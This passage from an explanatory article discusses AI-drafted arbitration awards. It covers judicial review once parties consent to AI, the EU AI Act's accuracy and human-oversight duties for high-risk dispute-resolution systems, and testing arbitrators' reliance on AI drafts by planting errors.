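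Consent to AI could narrow judicial review further. Arbitration Matters suggests that parties who agree to let an AI decide will have very few grounds for annulling the result, since a court annulled the Quebec award because the arbitrator departed from what the parties had agreed. Under AAA-ICDR's process, the parties agree to AI drafting but also to a decision by a human arbitrator. An arbitrator who signed drafts without reading them would arguably be breaking that agreement, but the losing party would struggle to prove it because they never see the draft.

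### What the EU AI Act will require

The European Union's AI Act will make some testing compulsory. It classes AI systems as high-risk if they are meant to help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts. Systems meant for similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, which includes arbitration, are also high-risk. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and to perform consistently throughout their lifetime. Providers must declare the level of accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties for systems of this kind from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

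The Act does not set a minimum accuracy or specify a metric for arbitration. A provider might therefore declare that its system agrees with 75% of past awards, even if a system that always upheld the claim would have agreed with 70%. The instructions are also written for the organisation that uses the system, so the parties may never see them. An institution that buys a system should ask for its clear-error rate on settled cases and the number of cases tested.

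Article 14, on human oversight, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of their own tendency to rely too much on the output. An on-screen warning might satisfy a regulator, but the institution would still need to plant errors to find out whether its arbitrators heeded the warning.
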